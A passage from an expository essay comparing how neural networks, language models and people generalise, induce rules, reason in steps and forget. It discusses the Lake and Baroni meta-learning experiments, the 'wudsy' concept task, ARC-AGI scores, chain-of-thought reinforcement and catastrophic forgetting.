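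The training data don't force this conclusion. They fit both the rule that "twice" repeats any action and the rule that it repeats only walking, running and looking. They even contain a misleading pattern, because every time the network saw "jump", the right answer was a single jump. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the networks' failure to memorising such patterns. The patterns are real, but a person would ignore them. So this is a test of inductive bias, like the choice between 14 and 16 after 2, 4, 8.

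Lake and Baroni reported that the networks failed "spectacularly" on this kind of test, but the networks did very well when the new commands were a random sample. After training on 80% of all commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right, and one trained on only 4% got about 93%. These networks could recombine parts if they had seen each part in many different settings.

The best network also did poorly on longer action sequences. When trained only on commands that took up to 22 actions, it correctly carried out 20.8% of commands that required more. Its score rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni gave it the number of actions to produce, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

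Other tests gave more mixed results. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks trained on "jump", "around" and "right" in various combinations had to interpret "jump around right". They did better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks also did better than the original ones, but their errors followed no pattern. A learner that had mastered the rule for "twice" would apply it consistently across verbs.

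### Practice at learning new languages

Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also tested people, because much of the earlier debate had relied on thought experiments about what people can do.

Twenty-five participants learned an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. The words had different meanings for different participants, but in one version "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. The other three words work like this:

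| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep = red, red, red |
| blicket | Puts the first colour on both sides of the second | wif blicket dax = green, red, green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it with what comes after | dax kiki lug = blue, red |

Nobody told the participants these rules. They saw 14 examples and then answered ten new questions. One of the harder questions was "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green, red, green, and "kiki" moves the blue from "lug" to the front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

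People got 80.7% of the answers right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had seen. In about a quarter of their mistakes, people gave one circle per word, as if "fep" were just another colour. In others they forgot to swap the order for "kiki". A second group of 29 people guessed what sentences meant without seeing any examples, and 17 of them gave answers that fitted the same three preferences: one circle per word, circles in the order of the words, and a different meaning for each sentence. People evidently bring biases to the task, which can lead them towards the rule or away from it.

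Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Their method teaches it to learn new languages from examples rather than to use a single language. A program generates a small language with random rules, some example sentences with their meanings, and questions about new sentences. The network receives the examples together with a question and has to produce the answer. Backpropagation adjusts its weights, and the process repeats with another language.

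"Dax" might mean a colour in one language and a swap in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights would not help the network. Learning to work out meanings from the examples in the input and combine them helps in every language. After the network had practised on 100,000 languages, the researchers fixed its weights and gave it the language people had learned, which had been kept out of training.

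| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the words' order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These figures are for the best of ten training runs, with answers drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. The same kind of network trained in the usual way on the 14 examples got nothing right in any of ten runs.

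The method also solved the old problem with "jump". Lake and Baroni shuffled which command word went with which action from one practice round to the next, and the resulting network got 0.22% of the "jump" commands wrong. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% wrong, although it made no mistakes on a random sample of new commands. But on the test with longer action sequences, the network trained with this method got every answer wrong.

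The match with people's errors is much less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the network to make those errors. In 20% of cases, the target answer during training came from a program that imitated the two typical human mistakes. The researchers chose that share to fit people's accuracy. The network still gave one circle per word far too often.

We can't tell from people's answers on the main task, even from their errors, whether they work more like the network or more like a program that manipulates symbols. Lake and Baroni scored each model by adding up the natural log of the probability it assigned to each answer people gave, so a score nearer zero is better. The network scored −358, and a symbolic program with the correct rules and the same tendency to make mistakes scored −357. The network was clearly better only at predicting the guesses people made without examples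 (−693 against −1,009), after it had been trained on other participants' guesses.

### Does the practice build the answer in?

The network's design contains no rules for combining words, so Lake and Baroni conclude that it learned its systematic behaviour from data. But a program with explicit rules produced all of that data, and scoring well in each of the 100,000 languages meant combining parts as a symbol system would. A critic can fairly reply that the symbol system is the theory and the network merely learned to implement it, which is the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma.

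Others think the network doesn't even get that far. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) makes three objections:

- Lake and Baroni never say how their training guarantees systematic behaviour, or what explains it when it appears.
- The results depend heavily on details of the practice languages. Beyond them, the network generalises worse than networks trained with standard methods for learning to learn.
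- The network doesn't behave systematically by a stricter standard, which includes ignoring arbitrary details, such as which symbol stands for what, and coping equally well with different grammars.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise reports several examples in which the network fails to combine parts correctly.

The demand for a guarantee seems too strong. People got one answer in five wrong on this task, and a theory that guaranteed perfect behaviour would need something extra to explain those errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that people who know a rule still make mistakes when they apply it. The other two objections are stronger because they concern what the network can do. Lake and Baroni concede much of them, writing that their method works when a new language resembles the practice languages, and that the network can't automatically handle kinds of generalisation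 it hasn't practised.

They also admit that no child practises on a long series of invented languages, but suggest that children might get a gentler form of this practice. Children become better at learning words and combining ideas between infancy and preschool, and they spend years at school learning to use symbols in mathematics and logic. If practice explains part of this improvement, systematicity would be partly a learned skill. This is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but the evidence for it so far is that practice improves systematicity in a transformer.

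Still, the experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network can't generalise systematically at all, because the network it tested does so at least as well as people within a small family of languages.

### What does "wudsy" mean?

Language models get no special practice with invented grammars, so they are a better test of what ordinary training can produce. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave language models a task that psychologists have long used to study how people form concepts (*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, 2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, 2026).

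The learner sees small sets of shapes that differ in size and colour and has to say which of them are "wudsy". After each set, it learns the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Of the 112 rules, the 34 simpler ones combine features with "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 compare an object with the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object". Each rule comes with about 75 objects, and the language models read descriptions instead of seeing pictures.

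The human answers came from a 2016 study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, who had also built the best existing model of how people do the task. That model is a modern version of the language of thought. It starts with logical operators, combines them into possible rules, and calculates how probable each rule is given the labels so far.

In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues checked whether any language model could do the task. This table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when a learner has had a chance to find the rule. The score for the model with logical operators comes from their second experiment.

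| | Rules with "and", "or" and "not" | Rules that compare objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| Model with built-in logical operators | 99.4% | 88.1% |

Two of the language models did about as well as people. The model with built-in logic did better than people, but that doesn't make it a better theory of human learning.

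The third experiment tested which model learns as people do. For every object, the researchers compared the share of people who called it wudsy with the probability a model gave that answer. They fine-tuned Gemma, a small language model from Google, on people's answers to some lists of objects and tested it on others. Gemma's probabilities explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than those of the model with built-in logic, which Piantadosi and colleagues had also fitted to human data.

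People's accuracy drops sharply when an object contradicts the rule they had in mind, and Gemma's often dropped at the same objects. When Gemma learned a rule, it usually learned it much as people did. The model with built-in logic often learned differently, and it learned some rules that most people never found. Accuracy alone doesn't account for Gemma's match with people, because a version fine-tuned on the correct labels reached 92.7% accuracy but explained only 57.6% of the variation.

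To test whether Gemma had learned a separate trick for each of the 112 rules, Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning in their fourth experiment. Gemma matched people on these about as well as before. The new rules shared components with the old ones, so this was a fairly modest recombination of familiar parts. For instance, Gemma was fine-tuned on "circle or blue, but not both" and then tested on "circle or not blue, but not both". When a rule used an idea that was missing from the fine-tuning, such as "the colour most of the objects have", the extra training made almost no difference.

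These results look like Centaur's, but Centaur could do well just by extrapolating a participant's habits. Gemma's input included only the correct labels, not people's earlier choices. To predict people's errors, it had to model, at least roughly, what they would infer from those labels.

The comparison with the logical model is less fair than it seems, though. Fine-tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma's weights, or more than 100 million numbers. The logical model has far fewer to adjust, so Gemma had more room to fit whatever patterns people's answers contain. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could have introduced an artefact they didn't rule out.

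A common worry is that language models merely imitate human text. Jake Russin, who works with Ellie Pavlick but had no part in the study, points out in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* that this worry applies here too. Roman Feiman, one of the study's authors, raised the narrower concern that a model's training text may have included something similar to the task.

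Direct copying is unlikely, because few people have written down which coloured shapes misled them about the word "wudsy". But a model could still learn from text which rules people tend to consider first. It would then have picked up the bias from people, so the match would tell us something about people but wouldn't be independent evidence that networks and people arrive at the same principle.

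### Puzzles with a new rule each time

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a test designed to minimize the benefit of prior practice. He objected that most tests measure skill. A program can become excellent at chess through huge amounts of practice or from knowledge its designers built in, so its score is weak evidence of how well it learns. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

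His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to produce the "after" for a new "before". Suppose the larger of two blue shapes turns red in the first pair, and the largest of three shapes turns red in the second. Most people will conclude that the rule is "colour the largest shape red". If the largest shape is on the left both times, "colour the leftmost shape red" fits too, and the solver has to choose or look for a third pair that settles it.

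Every puzzle has its own rule, which uses only basic ideas such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. Chollet took these ideas from research on core knowledge in infants. In principle, a solver therefore needs no language or school learning.

The first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use puzzles of this kind. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, though the later figure comes from OpenAI's own results table. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both versions as passive tests, in contrast to ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to act. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

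People can solve all of these games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses the record when it gets long.

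OpenAI had found in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve all six levels of a game when its reasoning was preserved. No leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Critics quoted by Live Science in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the 99.9% depends on software that OpenAI's rivals can't use. For comparing companies' models, 62.7% is the better figure, because the Standard harness is the same for every model. For comparing a model with a person, the higher figure seems no less fair. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and it would be odd to call a person bad at learning rules after taking that memory away. The Standard score also rose with the amount of reasoning the model did, from 38.6% at medium effort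 to 62.7% at maximum, while the higher score stayed above 98% at all of those settings.

Current models can work out unfamiliar rules by trying things, at least in puzzle games like ARC Prize's. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That is close to what Chollet wanted to measure, although counting actions leaves out the computation used to choose each one. According to Live Science, the foundation also points out that closed, fully predictable puzzle worlds don't capture the complexity of the real one.

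### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can sometimes produce the right grid using the wrong rule, such as colouring the leftmost shape red, and its score won't show the mistake. Researchers can start by asking the model which rule it uses. In their second experiment, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule for "wudsy" each time before it labelled the next objects.

Earlier research had shown that language models can invent plausible reasons for answers they were told to give, so the researchers turned GPT-4's stated rules into computer code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as GPT-4. For the simpler rules, the labels matched 96.3% of the time, which suggests that the stated rules were connected to GPT-4's answers.

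But these rules were often wrong. By the end of the list, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of the simpler cases, compared with 82.4% for the model with built-in logic. GPT-4 had particular trouble with "one or the other, but not both". It also tended to write long lists of features where a short rule would do. For "circle or blue", it gave the equivalent rule "blue or (yellow or green circle)".

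GPT-4 never found a correct rule when the true rule compared objects, and none of its final rules made any such comparison. When the true rule was "the only object that is a blue circle", it answered "small blue circle". This gave the right label for 98% of the objects, so a test of accuracy alone would have rated it nearly perfect. But for "one of the smallest", the same strategy produced a list of sizes and shapes that was right only 35% of the time.

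Asking for a rule may also change how a model does the task. When GPT-4 had to state the rules, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler ones and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the others. Without that request, it may have been using something other than the rules it stated. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may not share its failure to compare objects.

Astra's behaviour in the ARC games suggests that at least one of them works quite differently. ARC Prize found that it described each unfamiliar game in a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. These are symbols, but nobody designed them into the network, and some of them are in its written notes rather than its weights. People do something similar when they work out a problem on paper. The 1988 dilemma doesn't quite fit this case, because a network trained mostly by prediction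 and correction seems to have learned to make a symbol system when it needs one.

The notes are useful evidence because the model relies on them for later moves, rather than just writing them as explanations after the fact. But they don't show everything, because the 99.9% score came from the harness that also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning, which people outside OpenAI can't read.

It is even harder to find out what rules people use. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants to describe the rules they were following, but the descriptions were generally much vaguer than the rules their answers seemed to follow. Loo and colleagues therefore had no human rules to compare with GPT-4's. They suggest that people, too, may string features together as GPT-4 did instead of finding the short rule the experimenter had in mind. If so, GPT-4's long-winded rules would be closer to human thinking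 than the concise ones from the model with built-in logic. Better questions or higher payments might get people to describe their rules more exactly, but people may also be unable to put them into words.

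## Reasoning in steps

Bengio long thought that deep learning lacked the slower kind of thinking people use to work out a sum on paper, where each line depends on the one before. In the talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (2019), he said the field had progressed mostly in perception and other tasks that people do intuitively. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, he and his student Edward Hu wrote that large AI systems "do not think like humans do".

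The view reflected an old split in AI. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes two approaches. In the logic-inspired approach, the essence of intelligence was step-by-step reasoning, while in the brain-inspired approach, which the three researchers took, it was learning from data. By 2023 the brain-inspired approach had clearly succeeded at intuition, but reasoning still looked like a weakness. Reasoning models have since changed this, using surprisingly few new techniques.

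### Room to work

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the result becomes part of the input, and the model can continue from there. As *Exstill* (2026) recounts, researchers found in 2022 that asking a model to write out its steps improved its answers to arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. They called these written steps a *chain of thought*. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train its o1 models to write long chains before answering.

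This puzzle shows what the training rewards. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Suppose a model tries the puzzle four times:

| Attempt | What the model writes | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ball costs 10 cents. | $0.10 | 0 |
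| 2 | 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10 | $0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 | $0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | Try 10 cents. The total is $1.20, which is too much. Try 5 cents. | $0.05 | 1 |

A program checks only the final answers. In a simple version of the method, the training then changes the weights like this for each attempt:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × slope of ln P(attempt)

The slope shows which way to change each weight to make the attempt more probable. The average reward is 0.5, so attempts 3 and 4 count as +0.5 and become more probable, while attempts 1 and 2 count as −0.5 and become less probable. If all four had been right, the term in brackets would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the puzzle. This term is the difference between a reward and the average reward, much as the dopamine error is the difference between a reward and the expected reward.

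Nobody grades the steps, so attempt 4 earns the same reward as attempt 3 despite its false start. Checking and trying again therefore becomes more common if it tends to lead to right answers. Useless steps can also survive, since they don't reduce the reward for a right answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes both effects in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero learned to write longer and longer chains during reinforcement, and the related model R1 often checks its work several times after finding the right answer.

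A model can also use extra computation to make several short attempts at a problem instead of writing one long chain. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a reasoning model skipped its chain and made several short attempts at mathematical proofs, which a program could check. On one set of problems it succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a single long attempt, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Part of a long chain may therefore just be trying one option after another, and a model could try those options in parallel if something else can recognise a correct answer.

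### Roses and flowers

If models reason as people do, they should make similar mistakes. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." Its conclusion is true, but the argument is *invalid*, which means that true premises don't guarantee a true conclusion. The same reasoning would make cats flowers, because cats need water too.

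People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. In one classic experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists call the influence of a problem's subject matter on how people reason a *content effect*. Such effects were a major reason for distinguishing System 1 from System 2.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and five language models on newly written problems that the models could not have memorised. On the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", both did well, and the subject matter had no detectable effect on their accuracy. On arguments like the one about roses, both tended to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the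 premises. People and models also tended to get the same arguments wrong, even after the researchers accounted for validity and believability.

The third task was a famous puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Language models also did better with realistic rules, although the difference was clear in only three of the five models.

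The models' mistakes on this puzzle were less humanlike. People mostly chose the two cards named in the rule. Models chose that pair less often, and more often chose a card that could not break the rule, such as the F. How similar the models' errors were to people's also depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the content effects. Models may copy the poor reasoning in the text they learn from, as people may copy it from each other. Or people and models may develop the same bias separately, because most conclusions that people encounter in life and models encounter in text are true. Trusting a believable conclusion then usually helps, even when the argument for it is bad. Under the second explanation, the bias would reflect a shared principle, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

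### When the right answer is unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models, because they learn by predicting text, would do worse whenever the right answer is improbable text, even if the task is purely mechanical. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this was still true of o1.

One task given to o1 was decoding shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding means moving each letter back the same number of places, whether or not the result is a likely sentence. Yet o1 decoded 92% of the messages correctly when the answers were the most probable text and only 47% when they were the least probable. It also wrote more tokens for improbable answers, on this task and three others, including reversing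 a list of words.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people. Someone decoding a message might also guess the end of a familiar phrase and make more mistakes with nonsense. But a careful person with a pencil can look up each letter separately, so the difference would probably be much smaller than o1's.

The content effects may have the same origin. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted that the probability of the input also affects a model's performance, though less than the probability of the output does, and "roses are flowers" is a more likely sentence than "cats are flowers". The output's probability can't explain why believable conclusions sway a model, because the answer is "valid" or "invalid" whatever the argument is about. The same training that makes models do badly on ciphers could therefore make them resemble people on syllogisms.

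### Do the errors survive?

Some humanlike errors disappeared even before reasoning models arrived. According to *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, the oldest versions of GPT-3 gave no sensible answer to puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, somewhat later ones often gave the intuitive wrong answer, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports the same rise and fall in intuitive errors. These errors seem to have been a stage the models passed through. Even at that stage, the questions hardest for people were not always the hardest for the models.

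Related evidence on reasoning models comes from nudges, such as an option already selected on a form. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges but did not eliminate the effect. Running GPT-5 at low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as running it at minimal effort. More reasoning seems likely to bring a similar improvement on syllogisms, but responses to nudges don't test logic.

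Taking longer can help people too. In the Wason puzzle, the slowest 15% of participants, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on the realistic rules but not on the abstract ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time.

Probability affected o1 less than earlier models, but it could still have an effect without causing errors. o1 was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task. Its accuracy was 99.9% with the second letters, a rare version of the task, but it used far more tokens. A current model might decode every cipher correctly and still take longer on the improbable ones, so researchers have to look at effort as well as accuracy.

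### Time and tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people took. The first version covered four kinds of problem, and the version published in 2025 covered seven, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC's grid puzzles. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but measured models' reasoning in tokens, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware.

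*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared the number of tokens in DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought with people's response times. Within each kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that the chain's length explains only about a third of the variation in response times. Between the different kinds, the correlation was 0.97, but it is based on just seven data points. Arithmetic took the least effort for both the model and people, and the grid puzzles took the most.

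Longer problems also take people longer to read and give a model more to restate. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for this with 160 very short stories and 120 participants. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose the better of two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance.

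After this correction, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step, but its difference from R1 was small enough to be due to chance.

People chose the official answer 82.5% of the time on the stories R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on the ones it got wrong, which is no better than chance because there were two options. Arthur takes such shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. But some of the official answers may be debatable, in which case people and R1 share errors partly because they both disagree with the answer key.

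It matters where the link between tokens and time comes from. One clue is what happens when engineers train other models to copy R1's chains, a cheaper method called *distillation*. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports these average correlations with people's response times:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reasoning training | 0.56 |
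| Smaller models before copying R1 | 0.53 |
| The same models after copying R1 | 0.34 |

Hu and Wang attribute the match to reinforcement learning, but models without R1's training already showed most of it, and reinforcement learning seems to have added fairly little. The drop after copying does suggest that imitating the look of R1's reasoning isn't enough.

### What the critics say

Three published replies questioned the comparison. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model could write a long chain of reasoning even for 2 + 2. They suspected that the model had learned a habit of writing at length. Another reply pointed out that a chain may help a model reach an answer without describing the computation that produced it. Dujmović objected that a similar pattern of effort doesn't imply a similar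 method.

Hu and Wang tested two models at three effort settings and found that they matched people about equally well at each. Little can be concluded from this, because the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning chains in arithmetic. Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more useful. Sums with more numbers, more digits or a carry led to longer chains in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were clearly slower at sums with a carry when the problems used digits, but not when they used words, and the larger model's chains showed the same difference. A simple tendency to write at length would not easily produce this difference.

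Dujmović's objection is harder to answer, because two quite different systems could easily show the same pattern. Multiplying two 2-digit numbers by the school method takes four single-digit products, and multiplying two 4-digit numbers takes 16, so a pocket calculator that used this method would also need more steps for the second problem. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which found a similar link in decisions about online content, accepts this possibility too. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a match in how effort fits the problem, not that people and models follow the same procedure.

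### Research mathematics and children's contests

Models trained this way have become extremely good at mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, after Epoch fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But errors on that scale can't explain a score as low as 5%.

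Language models that solve hard problems have sometimes failed at easier ones. Tenenbaum notes that o1 scored among the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a very difficult mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe properly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect AIME score but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Contests for young children often rely on pictures, so poor vision may explain part of that result.

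More reasoning also helps with some tasks and not others. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, had people and models gather evidence and then make a decision. Longer reasoning greatly improved how well the models weighed the evidence. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports no significant gain from extra reasoning effort on two tests of understanding what other people think, and finds that long reasoning can worsen performance on more complex ones. *Exstill* reports that models trained to reason on general tasks have become worse at financial problems.

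GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, and its score on the children's contest is weak evidence about its successors. But GPT-6 Astra still has some gaps. For example, it scores lower on ARC Prize's games when the software doesn't preserve its reasoning between moves.

This unevenness is stronger evidence about how models learn than about how they solve problems afterward. A student needs children's mathematics to reach the AIME, so a person with a perfect score would rarely struggle with the earlier material. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to right answers on the training problems, and it does not require a model to learn the easier skills first.

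### A human principle or a trace of text?

Models might write more about hard problems because people do. A textbook gives more space to a difficult proof than to a simple sum, and a model could learn this by predicting the next word. The fairly high correlation in models without R1's training fits this explanation.

But the human wording can't be all that matters. De Varda points out that models' chains of reasoning often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. Arthur cites research in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the written steps on some tasks. In those cases, the extra computation must account for the benefit. Most plausibly, human text supplies methods such as setting up an equation or checking a result, and reinforcement keeps the ones that lead to right answers.

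On this evidence, people and reasoning models share the principle of spending more steps on problems whose parts have to be solved in order. This principle is so broad that a program for long division follows it too. The evidence for a shared mechanism is much weaker, because models can replace some of their long chains of steps with parallel attempts, and the models' errors only partly match people's.

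Language models may also arrange the parts of reasoning differently from brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a single network can learn both to answer quickly and to overrule its first answer, without a separate system for logic, whereas people's brains handle language and reasoning in different areas. Bengio was right that language models reasoned poorly in 2023, but it turned out that they largely needed room to work in steps and rewards for right answers, rather than a new kind of machine.

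## Learning after training, and from few examples

A person who works out a hard puzzle on Monday can usually solve a similar one faster on Tuesday. A language model may solve the first puzzle with a long chain of reasoning, but it has to start again on the second because its weights have not changed. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before they release a model. They could keep training it on whatever comes up in use, but new training tends to damage what a network learned earlier.

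### How a network forgets

Suppose a single unit has to predict whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It has an input for each of three features (wings, feathers and a beak) and one for each animal's name. All the weights start at 0. Training on a robin raises the four weights in use equally, until each is 0.25 and the output is 1.

The unit then trains only on a penguin, which has the same three features. The output for the penguin starts at 0.75, so the update rule lowers the three shared weights and the penguin's own weight until the output is 0. The robin's output also depends on the shared weights, so it falls to 0.44.

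| Training so far | Each shared weight | Robin's own weight | Penguin's own weight | Output for robin | Output for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Robin, then only penguin | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Robin, then both in turn | 0.14 | 0.57 | −0.43 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. The unit has enough weights for both animals, as the last row shows. Alternating between them works because any change that worsens the unit's output for the robin causes an error the next time the robin comes up, and the update that follows corrects it.

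Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the problem can be by giving a neural network a memory test used with people. In the test, people learn pairs of words, such as "locomotive" with "dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" with "banana". People who have learned the second list still remember more than half of the first. The network forgot nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

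### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Giving each new fact its own weights protects old knowledge, but it prevents the network from using what it knows about one thing to understand another. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, illustrate this tradeoff with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they mixed the single fact that a sparrow is a bird in with the old facts, the network also correctly answered what sparrows have and can do, because it represented the sparrow much like a robin or a canary. When they trained it only on penguins, it began to treat animals in general, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly.

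They argue that the brain avoids this problem by using two systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores a compressed record of each event almost immediately. It uses few neurons for each record, so the records of similar events overlap very little. The cortex learns slowly and its records overlap a lot, which lets it learn what many events have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its records, including during sleep, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the cortex. McClelland and Goddard (1996), in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe the hippocampus as "replaying" events to the cortex between new experiences. The cortex therefore gets a mixture of old and new examples, as in the robin example.

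This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus can't form new memories of events and often lose those from the preceding months or years, but keep much older ones. The animal evidence is more precise. Rats that had the hippocampus surgically destroyed within a day of a frightening experience showed no memory of where it had happened, while rats that had the operation later remembered much better. If memories simply faded, the rats with the older memory should have done worse, so something must have moved or changed the memory in the meantime.

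The two systems don't completely protect people from interference. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn task A, then task B, then return to A. When B resembled A, both learned B faster but then made more mistakes on A. Some people kept the tasks separate, which prevented those mistakes but lost them much of the benefit. Catastrophic forgetting therefore seems to be an extreme form of a trade-off that people also face.

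### A network's fast route

Language models also have a fast way to learn. Given the input "oiseau: bird; chien: dog; chat: cat; chien:", a model can answer "dog" even if it has never seen any French. This is *in-context learning*, where the model adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Ordinary training, which changes the weights, is *in-weights learning*. In-context learning may be a kind of error correction. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that small transformers, trained to find the rule linking pairs of numbers, gave nearly the same answers as a program that ran gradient descent on the examples in the input.

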